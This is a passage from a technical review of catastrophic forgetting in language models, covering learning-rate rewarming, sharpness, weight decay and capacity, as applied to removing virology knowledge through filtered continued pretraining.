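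The researchers compared the main directions of the models' internal activations before and after fine-tuning. At equal training loss, these directions had rotated further in the models trained with higher learning rates. The researchers then took individual updates from the first 100 steps and measured rotation and loss at points along each one. Rotation grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell by less and less. For example, if doubling a step doubles the rotation but lowers the loss only one and a half times as much, reaching a given loss with the doubled steps takes a third more rotation.

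Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same pattern in models with only 6 million parameters. They pretrained the models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, each to a fixed loss. High learning rates during fine-tuning caused more forgetting of English. Lowering the rate reduced forgetting up to a point, below which halving it doubled the number of steps and produced about the same final model.

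These results all come from fine-tuning on a narrow new subject, which gives the model no practice in its other abilities. Retained text would give it practice in nearly everything except the removed domain. So I would expect a high learning rate to make the model forget virology faster than the rest, but these experiments can't confirm that, because they measured general abilities and had no retained text to protect them. Learning-rate sweeps in continued pretraining are closer to this case.

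### Distance and curvature

The amount of forgetting depends on the starting checkpoint as well as on the run. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* separates the two with a standard approximation. Let $\theta$ be the starting weights, $\Delta$ the total change that training makes, $g$ the gradient of the loss at the start, and $H$ the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. For a small change,

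$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\approx g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

After long pretraining $g$ is small, and the second term dominates:

$$\text{forgetting}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta=\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

The learning rate and the length of the run largely determine the distance $\|\Delta\|$. The relevant sharpness is the curvature $\kappa$ in the direction the weights move. The first term may also matter for the loss on a single domain, since only the average gradient has to be near zero. The formula therefore suits general ability better than virology.

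Suppose a model has a sharp direction with a curvature of 100 and a flat one with a curvature of 1. A run moves the weights by 0.05 along the sharp direction and by 0.2 along the flat one. The predicted rise in loss is

$$\tfrac12\left(100\times0.05^2+1\times0.2^2\right)=\tfrac12\,(0.25+0.04)=0.145\ \text{nats}$$

The sharp direction accounts for 86% of the damage, although the weights moved only a quarter as far along it as along the other. Doubling both curvatures would double the rise to 0.29 nats, while doubling both movements would quadruple it to 0.58. So if doubling the learning rate doubled the distance the weights moved, it would quadruple the forgetting.

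The researchers tested the formula on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code, using the actual weight changes to predict the loss. The predicted loss was usually higher than the observed loss. The two were close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the gap grew at higher rates and for models with longer pretraining. The fourfold increase is therefore better read as an upper limit, and the formula is least accurate at the high rates a developer would choose to cause forgetting.

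### Why learning-rate decay makes a checkpoint fragile

The curvature of a checkpoint depends partly on the learning rate at which its training ended. If the loss has curvature $h$ along some direction, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by $1-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $\eta h$ is greater than 2, each step ends farther from the minimum than it began, and the weights leave the region. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below about $2/\eta$. Networks also tend to drift into regions of higher curvature as they train, until they reach this limit.

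The sharpness limit is about 6,700 with a learning rate of 3e-4, and about 67,000 with 3e-5. The exact figures don't carry over to AdamW, which rescales its steps, but lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining still lets the model settle in regions of the loss surface that were too sharp before.

Rofin and colleagues looked for this in saved checkpoints of five language models. Computing the curvature of such large models directly was impractical, so they estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. This estimate rose over the course of pretraining. The most informative cases were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), which both used a warmup-stable-decay schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat while the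 rate was constant, then rose steeply once the decay began.

When the researchers fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints in the same way, forgetting also jumped where the decay began. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since other things also change near the end of a run. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* provides some of the missing causal evidence, because its researchers pretrained their own models and deliberately varied the schedule.

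*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports runs in which 60-million-parameter models were trained on 192 billion tokens with learning-rate decays of different lengths, then fine-tuned on code. For a given loss on code, the model with the shortest decay, 5% of the run, forgot the least, although a 20% decay gave the lowest pretraining loss. Raising the peak learning rate of pretraining also reduced forgetting, even where it made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule forgot less than models trained with a cosine schedule, which spends much more of the run at reduced rates.

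The researchers also reduced sharpness directly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which moves the weights a short way to a point with higher loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from places where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, but each step takes about twice the compute. When two 60-million-parameter models were fine-tuned on code to the same loss, pretraining loss rose by 0.5 in the ordinary model and by 0.1 in the one trained with SAM. The SAM model also had lower measured curvature along the fine-tuning direction.

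The largest test used OLMo 2 1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. The researchers trained it on another 50 billion, with either SAM or AdamW. The two versions scored almost the same on general benchmarks (42.9 and 43.2 points). The researchers then fine-tuned both on several datasets and compared how many points each lost.

| Fine-tuning data | Forgetting with SAM, compared with AdamW |
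|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% less |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% less |
| Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% less |
| MusicPile (music) | no improvement |

The exception for music is a warning that low average sharpness doesn't guarantee low curvature in the particular direction in which training on a new dataset moves the weights. Nobody can tell beforehand in which direction filtered web text will move the weights that hold a model's knowledge of virology.

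### Choosing between checkpoints

All of these experiments were meant to produce a model that forgets little. The standard recipe helps a developer who wants the opposite, because AdamW, a cosine schedule and a long decay to a low final learning rate produce a sharp model that later training disrupts easily. Some developers, including those of OLMo and SmolLM3, also publish checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. For speed of forgetting alone, the fully decayed checkpoint would be a better starting point than one saved just before the decay.

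I would not put much weight on this advantage. The noise test measures sharpness for pretraining text in general, so a sharp model should also lose abilities that the developer wants to keep. Training on retained text might restore those abilities while leaving virology damaged, but none of these studies tried it. The advantage may also be brief. Rewarming lowers the stability limit again, and a high learning rate should drive the model out of the sharp region early in the run. After that, models from both starting points would be in similarly flat regions. The experiments with invented biographies also showed that a steep early drop can partly reverse.

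### Long training and limited capacity

Longer pretraining can also make a model lose more when it is fine-tuned. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks and fell to the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. OLMo-7B showed no such reversal at up to 3 trillion tokens.

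Those checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To remove that difference, the researchers trained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and decayed each model's learning rate to zero. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise hurt its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same result.

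Rofin and colleagues suspect that learning-rate decay, more than the number of tokens, makes long-trained models fragile. The controlled runs don't fully settle this, since a longer cosine run also takes more steps at low rates. But sharpness stayed flat in SmolLM3 and Apertus while the learning rate was constant, even though the models trained on a great deal of text during those stretches. That is hard to explain if tokens alone were responsible. I think decay causes most of the increase, and that a model trained for longer has also learned more that it could lose.

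A mathematical model by Springer and colleagues makes this second idea precise. In a two-layer linear network, training picks up features one at a time, starting with the strongest. A newly learned feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also gives noise in the weights one more thing to spoil. With noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in a network of width $d$, the net change in loss from learning the feature is at least

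$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.1, noise cancels at least a tenth of the benefit of a feature with strength 1, and all the benefit of a feature with strength 0.1. A rare subject contributes little to the average loss, so its features would probably be weak and among the first to lose all their benefit. However, the formula assumes equal noise in every direction, while training on retained text mostly disturbs the directions that text uses, so the formula probably overstates the risk to a specialist subject.

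Long-trained models also forget because their capacity is limited. Marek and colleagues cite earlier estimates that a modern language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or about 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. Once that space is full, the model can learn something new only by overwriting something old.

They showed this with two models of that size, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in all. They then taught both models Spanish while penalizing any change in the models' predictions on text like their pretraining data. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the saturated one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, at any penalty setting. They also compared models of different sizes with equal pretraining loss, and the larger ones forgot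 less.

Their capacity experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters, and they inferred capacity from size and training length without measuring what the models had stored. The OLMo result still fits their explanation, since OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter and OLMo-7B only about 430.

Forgetting would be easiest to cause in a small model with very long training. The matched 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues, by contrast, were trained on only about 80 tokens per parameter, so they may have enough spare capacity to learn a lot of retained text without displacing the filtered subject. Dangerous knowledge is also more of a worry in large models than in small ones. Displacement requires new information, so repeating retained text the model already knows well would do little to displace virology.

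### Domains that were there from the start

Most research on forgetting studies knowledge that a model learned shortly before losing it. Knowledge of a removed domain is usually older, because medicine and biology appear throughout web text and the model trains on them from the start of pretraining. There is fairly direct evidence that this early exposure makes a domain harder to overwrite. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that later training erodes a subject less if it made up a few percent of the pretraining mix than if the model first saw it after pretraining.

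In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with or without some music data mixed in. They then trained every model on the music data until it stopped improving, and finally on 200 million tokens of chemistry. After the music stage, the models were almost equally good at music, whether or not their pretraining had included music data. After the chemistry stage, those pretrained on more music data had kept more of that ability. The largest music dataset had 300 million tokens, so a full pass over it made up only about 3% of pretraining.

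Models that saw music early also saw more of it in total, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music text once. They varied only how they split the music between pretraining and the separate music stage. Models that saw more of it in pretraining were worse at music before the chemistry training but tended to be better at it afterwards. The researchers conclude that dividing the music between the two stages works better than putting it all in either one. A removed domain usually had no separate stage, so it is closest to the case with all the music in pretraining, which was not the best for retention. Early mixing also helped with instruction data in place of music, and in models with a billion parameters.

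DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, also from 2026, reports that mixing in specialist data early protects general knowledge during later fine-tuning on the same data. It doesn't test whether the specialist knowledge survives later training on other data.

Feng and colleagues explain their result with a two-layer linear network, and their explanation connects to the earlier projection argument. Some of the network's features respond only to the specialist subject. If pretraining includes the subject, even as a small fraction of the data, the network can develop these features. Otherwise they stay at zero, because in this kind of network a feature that starts at zero never grows. Later training on the subject can then use only features that other subjects also use. Training on a third subject adjusts these shared features and overwrites what they held. Any specialized features receive no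 gradient from the new data, so they keep their values.

The strongest reason to expect slow forgetting in filtered continued pretraining is that an effective filter removes the texts that would activate the specialized features, which also protects those features from change. Virology knowledge that depends on features shared with the rest of biology is more exposed to change, but the retained biology text will keep many of those features in use. The model should forget a domain much more easily if it learned that domain in a late training stage and saw little of it in the original mix.

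Real networks don't separate their features this neatly, and in the experiments early exposure reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it. The chemistry stage was also only a fiftieth as long as pretraining, whereas a continued run could last for hundreds of billions of tokens. Over a run that long, weight decay also causes forgetting, because it shrinks even the weights that receive no gradient.

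## Rewarming: raising the learning rate again

A released model has usually finished training at a tenth of its peak learning rate or less, so a developer who continues its training first has to decide how far to raise the rate again. Gupta and colleagues tested this in 2023, and Ibrahim and colleagues extended the experiments in 2024. Both groups started with a model of about 400 million parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile while its learning rate fell from 3e-4 to 3e-5. They continued training on about 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, and Ibrahim and colleagues also tried 200 billion tokens of German web text. In the rewarmed runs, the learning rate rose to half the original peak (1.5e-4), the same peak (3e-4) or twice the peak (6e-4), then decayed to a tenth of its new peak. A baseline run stayed at 3e-5 throughout.

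### What a higher peak changed

The whole Pile can stand in for a removed domain, although these experiments did not remove one. Models trained from scratch on only SlimPajama or only German serve as references that were not trained on the Pile. Their Pile losses were 2.51 and 3.97, compared with 2.17 for the starting checkpoint. The table gives the final Pile losses from Ibrahim and colleagues and the share of the gap closed, calculated from those losses.

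| Peak learning rate | Pile loss after SlimPajama | Gap closed | Pile loss after German | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e-5, constant | 2.42 | 74% | 3.22 | 58% |
| 1.5e-4 | 2.43 | 76% | 3.47 | 72% |
| 3e-4 | 2.44 | 79% | 3.56 | 77% |
| 6e-4 | 2.48 | 91% | 3.63 | 81% |

Higher peak learning rates caused more forgetting with both corpora, and the constant low rate caused the least. But the differences were small given that the highest peak was twenty times the constant rate. Even the model trained without rewarming closed most of the gap, so a model also forgets a good deal at a low rate when it trains on hundreds of billions of tokens.

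Rewarming seems to matter more for how soon the forgetting happens. With a peak learning rate of 3e-4, loss on the Pile rose by as much as 0.35 within the first 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama, whereas with a constant learning rate it had risen by only 0.25 after 300 billion. Part of that early rise later reversed, so it overstates the advantage of rewarming. Still, a developer who wants to save money on retraining cares mostly about the early part of the run.

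The 91% in the last row may be unreliable. That run ended at a learning rate of 6e-5, four times the final rate of the run with the lowest peak, and further decay might have restored some of the model's performance on the Pile. Each setting also had only one run, and a rounding error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the SlimPajama percentages by three points.

The higher peaks did not visibly hurt learning of the new text. Final loss on SlimPajama was 2.55 at the constant rate, 2.51 with a peak of 1.5e-4, and 2.50 with either of the higher peaks. Doubling the original peak would therefore have helped someone trying to forget the Pile without raising this loss. But the loss is only an average over a broad corpus, and benchmark scores from larger models look worse.

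Ibrahim and colleagues also continued training a model with about 10 billion parameters on SlimPajama, rewarming it to its original peak learning rate of 1.2e-4. Its loss on the Pile rose from 1.75 to 1.98, which is 70% of the way to the 2.08 of a same-sized model trained only on SlimPajama. The small model's loss rose 79% of the way when rewarmed to its original peak. The larger model may forget less because of its size, as the researchers believe, but it also trained at a lower learning rate, so the two effects are hard to separate.

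A filtered web corpus would resemble the original training text much more closely than German resembles the Pile. The SlimPajama runs are therefore the better guide, though even they change the text more than a filter would. They also offer a natural test of forgetting a single domain, because the Pile includes a large collection of biomedical papers from PubMed and SlimPajama's seven sources do not. The averages hide any such forgetting, but Ibrahim and colleagues released checkpoints from most of their runs, so measuring the loss on PubMed articles separately would take little compute. SlimPajama's web pages contain plenty of medicine, so this would resemble forgetting when a filter misses some of the text it should remove.

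### Damage without any change of data

Rewarming raises the loss even when the text stays the same, so by itself it does not select what the model forgets. In Ibrahim and colleagues' runs, rewarming alone accounted for about 0.10 of the 0.35 rise in Pile loss with a peak learning rate of 3e-4, and for about 0.20 of the 0.45 rise with a peak of 6e-4. Continued training on the Pile at the constant rate did not raise the loss in this way.

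A simple model explains most of this. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$ the curvature. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so plain gradient descent takes the step

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta h)\,w-\eta\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is random noise with variance $s^2$. The weight never settles at the minimum. It keeps jittering around it, and the average excess loss comes out as

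$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta h)}\approx\frac{\eta s^2}{4}$$

when $\eta h$ is well below 2. The excess is proportional to the learning rate. If going from 3e-5 to 3e-4 costs 0.10 nats, going to 6e-4 should cost 0.21, which is very close to the 0.20 that the researchers saw. AdamW behaves differently in detail, and real networks have more than one direction, so the agreement is partly luck. But the model also makes it clear why so much of the damage is temporary, since the jitter shrinks again when the rate comes down.

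The final losses are consistent with this. With the 3e-4 peak, the increase in Pile loss fell from its maximum of 0.35 to 0.27 by the end of the SlimPajama run. With the 6e-4 peak, it fell from 0.45 to 0.31. These recoveries of 0.08 and 0.14 are slightly smaller than the increases that rewarming alone had caused. Most of the remaining increase seems to come from long training on different text.

### Where selectivity would have to come from

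The jitter affects every weight that receives a gradient from the retained text, and it damages the model's knowledge of virology to the extent that this knowledge relies on those weights. For a filtered run to hurt virology more than other abilities, the difference has to arise afterwards, as training on the retained text repairs the abilities it exercises but not the damage to virology. This is an inference, because none of the rewarming experiments measured a removed domain and the retained text separately.

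Suppose rewarming raises the loss on both virology and retained text by 0.10 nats, and further training then reverses the whole increase on retained text. If that training also lowers the virology loss by 0.03 nats, the virology loss stays 0.07 nats higher than before rewarming. If it lowers the virology loss by 0.08 nats, because virology uses nearly the same weights as the rest of biology, the remaining increase is only 0.02 nats.

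Some evidence suggests that rewarming may not cause lasting forgetting. When Gupta and colleagues continued training a model on the Pile, its perplexity on the Pile and on SlimPajama rose and fell together. They suggest that the model climbs out of a minimum during warmup and returns towards the same minimum as the learning rate decays. A model that returned to its old minimum would also regain its knowledge of virology.

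When they trained on SlimPajama instead, the two perplexities no longer moved together, so changing the text can lead the model to a different minimum. A filter that removes a fraction of a percent of the text changes the mix far less than switching corpora does, so the new minimum would lie close to the old one. Recovering performance on the retained text would then probably restore much of the virology too. Rewarming should work better when the filter removes a larger subject, such as all of medicine.

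Models also take time to recover from rewarming. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the constant-rate run had a lower loss on SlimPajama than any rewarmed run for the first 100 billion tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that their rewarmed models did not recover quickly, even on the Pile. Both groups spread the decay over hundreds of billions of tokens, which kept the rate high for a long time. A shorter schedule would let the model recover sooner, but a developer who rewarms for a few billion tokens and stops near the peak rate will have a model that is worse at everything.

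### Comparing rates at the same loss

The runs with higher peak learning rates also learned more from the new text, which could explain some of their extra forgetting. Marek and colleagues controlled for this in their English-to-Spanish experiments by stopping every run at the same Spanish loss, and higher rates still caused more forgetting.

At the lowest learning rates, the rate no longer affected the final model, and the rate times the number of steps stayed constant. Lowering the rate further makes the weights follow the same path in smaller steps.

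In that low range, raising the learning rate only saves compute. The model loses the same knowledge in fewer tokens, and the balance between removed and retained subjects stays the same. Above that range, the model forgets more of its old abilities for the same progress on the new text. A developer who only wants speed can therefore raise the rate to the top of the low range with little risk. At higher rates, the extra forgetting may fall on the removed domain, but it may also fall on subjects the developer wants to keep.

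One experiment by Marek and colleagues makes rewarming look more promising. They mixed English text back into the Spanish batches and found that the models could then train at a high rate, reach the target loss much sooner, and keep most of their English. In a filtered run, the retained text would serve the same purpose for every subject except the removed one. The experiment doesn't establish that a subject left out of the replay would be lost, because the replayed English was a sample of everything in the pretraining text. It does make it plausible that replay can protect the other subjects while the rate is high. However, the experiment used models with 6 million parameters, far smaller than anything a developer would release.

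In Rofin and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the main directions of the models' activations rotated quickly in the first steps and more slowly after that, and they rotated further early on in runs with higher learning rates. A short period at a high rate may therefore cause much of the disruption that a long one would. It is again unknown whether this disruption would be selective, since those models were trained on dialogues, with no general text.

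### A bound on the forgetting in each step

In 2026 there is also a formula that links forgetting to the learning rate one step at a time. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove that a step of plain gradient descent raises the loss on old data by at most

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L_B}+C_2\,\eta^2L_B$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on the current batch and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network.

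To prove this, the researchers first assume that the weights and inputs stay within fixed limits, which caps how much a change in the weights can alter any prediction. Next, they expand the change in an old prediction around the current weights. The weights move a distance equal to the learning rate times the length of the gradient. The leading term of the expansion is proportional to that distance, and the remainder is proportional to its square. Finally, they bound the gradient, which depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that gap to a constant times the square root of the loss.

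If the learning rate is fixed, the leading term is four times as large on a batch with a loss of 4 as on one with a loss of 0.25. Prashant and colleagues cancel this by setting

$$\eta=\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L_B}}$$

with a constant $\kappa$ that they tune. The model takes small steps while the new material is unfamiliar and larger ones as it learns. In practice they use an average of recent batch losses and never let the rate exceed 5e-5.

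They taught Qwen3-4B, a public model with 4 billion parameters, facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.5% accuracy on the new facts but lowered scores on four general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points. The adaptive rate reached 83.3% accuracy and raised the benchmark average by 0.1 points. A small fixed rate lowered the average by only 1.5 points but reached 65.8% accuracy. Across six combinations of model and task, the adaptive rate reduced forgetting by 93%.

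Reversing the rule would mean taking the largest steps on the batches with the highest loss. That suggests raising the learning rate quickly to its peak at the start of a run, when the text is least familiar, and perhaps putting the hardest retained documents there. There are several reasons to expect little benefit from this reversal.

The formula gives an upper limit on forgetting, so raising that limit doesn't necessarily make the model forget more. The limit is also the same for all old data, so it can't be used to target virology. A filtered run leaves hardly anything to adjust, because batches of two million tokens of mixed web text have nearly the same average loss, and the square root of the loss changes by only 12% between 2.0 and 2.5 nats. Much of that loss comes from unpredictable words. On such text, the gradients from individual tokens largely cancel out over a batch, so the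 actual change is much smaller than the bound allows.

Unfamiliar text can make a model forget. The German runs raised the loss on the Pile by more than a nat, several times as much as SlimPajama did. But they also damaged the rest of the model's English, so a developer would gain nothing by choosing unfamiliar text merely because its loss is high. For filtered continued pretraining, the useful part of the bound is the factor $\eta$.

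### Warmup and the optimizer reset

A developer also has to choose how quickly the learning rate climbs. Gupta and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues tried warmups lasting 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the run, all with a peak of 3e-4. In the longer runs, 1% is about 1,300 steps, or 3 billion tokens. At first, models with a shorter warmup forgot the Pile faster and learned the new text faster. Without any warmup, the loss spiked briefly. After 50 billion tokens, the length of the warmup made little difference to the loss on either the old or the new text, so the spike had caused no lasting forgetting measurable by the loss.

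The stability limit from the previous section may explain the spike. In a direction with a curvature of 20,000, a model is stable at a learning rate of 3e-5. Raising the rate to 3e-4 at once makes $1-\eta h$ equal to −5, so every step puts the model five times as far from the minimum as before, on the other side. Rofin and colleagues mention the usual description of this, that the optimizer "catapults" the model out of the region. With a warmup of 1,300 steps, the rate slowly crosses the limit of 1e-4 after about 430 steps, which gives the model time to move somewhere flatter. These figures hold for plain gradient descent and are only a rough guide to AdamW. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the spike to the combination of the high initial rate, the unfamiliar text and the freshly reset optimizer.

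The result about warmup length may not hold at higher peak learning rates. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) concludes that lower peaks often favor a short warmup, whereas higher peaks favor one that grows with the length of the run. Both earlier groups varied the warmup only at the peak their model had already trained with. A developer who doubles that peak should probably use a longer warmup, at least to preserve general ability.

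Skipping the warmup could matter more in a very short run. At the batch size Ibrahim and colleagues used, one billion tokens are only about 440 steps, which leaves no time for the initial differences to fade. But the extra damage would also affect performance on retained text, and the experiments with invented biographies showed that an early collapse is easily mistaken for erasure. A relearning test would be essential before crediting the spike with erasure.

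Resetting AdamW's running averages makes even less difference. On the first step after a reset, the averages contain a single gradient, so $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 1 or −1 and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient is. At 3e-4 that would be a large step, but with a warmup the first step is tiny. If the averages are kept, they fade quickly. With the usual decay factor of 0.95 for the squared gradients, those from before the restart make up only 0.6% of the average after 100 steps. Ibrahim and colleagues compared keeping the averages with resetting them and found about the same losses after 40 billion tokens. A developer can reset them without expecting any lasting effect on forgetting.

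### How high the peak can go

The peak is therefore the choice that matters, and a higher one helps only as long as the model survives it. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, provide the best recent measurements of what happens beyond that point. They continued training an 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on 6 trillion tokens, on 55 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. The best learning rate was 5e-5. Ten times that rate was clearly too much:

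| Test | Score at 5e-5 | Score at 5e-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.8 | 18.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.7 | 31.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.3 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 77.2 | 75.5 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 71.0 | 72.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 51.3 | 47.6 |

A second model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, did best at a learning rate of 1e-4. Its average score fell from 57.9 to 50.8 at 5e-4. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drops to catastrophic forgetting.

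These scores weaken the hope that retained text will repair the damage to the abilities it covers. Mathematics and code each made up 9% of the training text, yet they were among the abilities that suffered most. Training on those subjects did not protect them at the high learning rate, at least within 55 billion tokens. The training text may have been a poor substitute for the data that originally taught the models those skills, and the comparison is with a lower rate rather than with the starting checkpoint. Even so, a developer trying to remove virology could easily lose programming ability.

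The damage at 5e-4 also seems to conflict with the 400-million-parameter runs, which reached 6e-4 without a worse loss on SlimPajama. But larger models generally train at lower rates, and the 8-billion-parameter model had seen twenty times as much text. Long pretraining also likely makes a model sharper, which lowers the learning rate at which it becomes unstable. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* and Marek and colleagues both found that a high peak rate in pretraining makes a model more resistant to later forgetting, so the right peak for rewarming depends on how the model was pretrained as well as its size. It therefore makes more sense to set the new peak as a multiple of the model's original peak than to copy a rate from another model.

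Batch size also affects the limit. Averaging the gradient over more text reduces the noise variance $s^2$ in proportion, so in the simple model the excess loss depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. In one test, Zhou and colleagues chose the settings as if the 8-billion-parameter model had not been trained before. This doubled the learning rate to 1e-4 and cut the batch to a third, making the ratio six times as large. They report that training was unstable and the loss initially diverged, although the final average was only 0.9 points lower. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a set limit, gives some protection against single bad batches. Gupta and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both used a limit of 1.0, and there is no obvious reason to loosen it in a reversed recipe.

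For ordinary continued pretraining, developers now often choose the learning rate by trial. *Thomson* (2026) describes short pilot runs at each model size that vary only the learning rate. The developers then use the rate with the lowest stable training loss. The same procedure would work for forgetting, with a different criterion. Each pilot would need a filtered run and an unfiltered control, both ending with a short decay so that temporary damage can disappear. Among the peak rates at which performance on the retained text recovers, the developer would then pick the one that gives the widest gap between the two runs on the removed domain.

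On the present evidence, the original peak learning rate is the natural starting point, with pilots at half and twice that rate. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues, that means 1.5e-4, 3e-4 and 6e-4, with a warmup of about 1% and a reset optimizer. The model has already trained stably at 3e-4, although it was in a flatter region at the time. The pilots should also include code and mathematics benchmarks, because the average loss on retained text can look normal while those abilities decline. If they have not recovered after the learning rate decays, the peak was too high, even if the model has also forgotten much of its virology.

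## How long forgetting takes: cumulative learning rate and weight decay

After choosing a peak learning rate, the developer has to decide how long to train, which depends on how quickly the model forgets the removed domain. Weight decay steadily shrinks whatever the old text left in the weights, and updates from the retained text overwrite some of it. The effect of weight decay is simple enough to calculate in advance.

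### What weight decay removes

We can rearrange AdamW's update for one weight as

$$w_t=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_{t-1}-\eta_t u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the rescaled gradient. Each step multiplies everything already in the weight by $1-\eta_t\lambda$ and then adds something new. After $n$ steps of continued pretraining, the fraction of the starting value that survives is

$$F=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\eta_t\lambda)\approx\exp\left(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n}\eta_t\right)$$

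The approximation holds because $\ln(1-x)$ is almost exactly $-x$ when $x$ is tiny, and $\eta\lambda$ is at most 0.00003 in the example below. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) uses this factor to estimate how much a finished model still depends on text from early in its training.

The sum in the exponent is the cumulative learning rate. Two schedules with the same sum leave the same fraction of the old weights, even if one has its high rates early and the other late. With a weight decay of 0.1, half remains when the sum reaches 6.9, and 1% when it reaches 46.

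As an example, we assume a weight decay of 0.1 for the 132,366-step run of Ibrahim and colleagues. At a constant learning rate of 3e-5, the rates add up to 3.97, so weight decay alone would shrink the starting weights to $e^{-0.397}$, or about 67%, of their original size. Under a cosine schedule from 3e-4 to 3e-5, the average rate is about 1.65e-4 and the rates add up to 21.8, which would leave about 11%. The table adds shorter runs with the same batch size, each with its own complete schedule.

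| Tokens | Steps | Left at constant 3e-5 | Left with cosine, 3e-4 to 3e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 441 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 10 billion | 4,410 | 98.7% | 93% |
| 100 billion | 44,100 | 88% | 48% |
| 300 billion | 132,366 | 67% | 11% |

At the usual setting, weight decay does almost nothing in a short run. A developer could compensate by raising it, because its effect depends only on the product of weight decay and cumulative learning rate. With a weight decay of 1, the cosine run of 10 billion tokens would leave 48% of the old weights, the same share as a run ten times as long with a weight decay of 0.1.

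### What the calculation leaves out

The factor describes single weights, but a model's behavior depends on products of weights. If a feature passes through two layers, its effect falls to 45% when both shrink to 67%, and to about 1% when both shrink to 11%. But a normalization step cancels any shrinkage that affects all of its inputs equally. Developers also often exempt some weights from decay, such as token embeddings.

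The calculation also ignores the effect of training on the retained text. When decay weakens knowledge that helps predict this text, the loss rises slightly and the gradient restores it. Knowledge used only for virology isn't restored, so weight decay is, in principle, selective in a way that rewarming alone is not. How much it removes depends on how many features a real model uses only for virology, which is unknown.

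For weights that the retained text does use, the factor leaves out overwriting, which turns out to be the faster process.

### Forgetting runs faster than weight decay

In work first released in 2024, Bordt and colleagues studied data contamination, in which test questions end up in the training text and inflate a model's score on the test. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, then inserted test questions into the next 2.5 billion, repeating some of them up to 144 times. After another 2.5 billion tokens without those questions, the model still scored higher on them than on comparable questions it had never seen. After 12.5 billion tokens the advantage had disappeared, even for the questions it had seen 144 times.

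The researchers then continued training from the contaminated model with four values of weight decay, keeping everything else the same. Higher values made the model forget sooner. They followed the forgetting over 62,500 steps with a weight decay of 0.1, while 120 steps were enough at the highest value. In all four cases, the advantage on the inserted questions shrank faster than the factor $F$. The model also forgot without weight decay, so decay speeds up forgetting but isn't necessary for it.

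The rewarming experiments are consistent with this. The run that stayed at a learning rate of 3e-5 kept about two thirds of its starting weights by the calculation above, yet it closed 74% of the gap on the Pile.

Complete forgetting required new text. When the researchers trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage on the inserted questions leveled off above zero. This supports the earlier argument that repeating familiar retained text displaces little.

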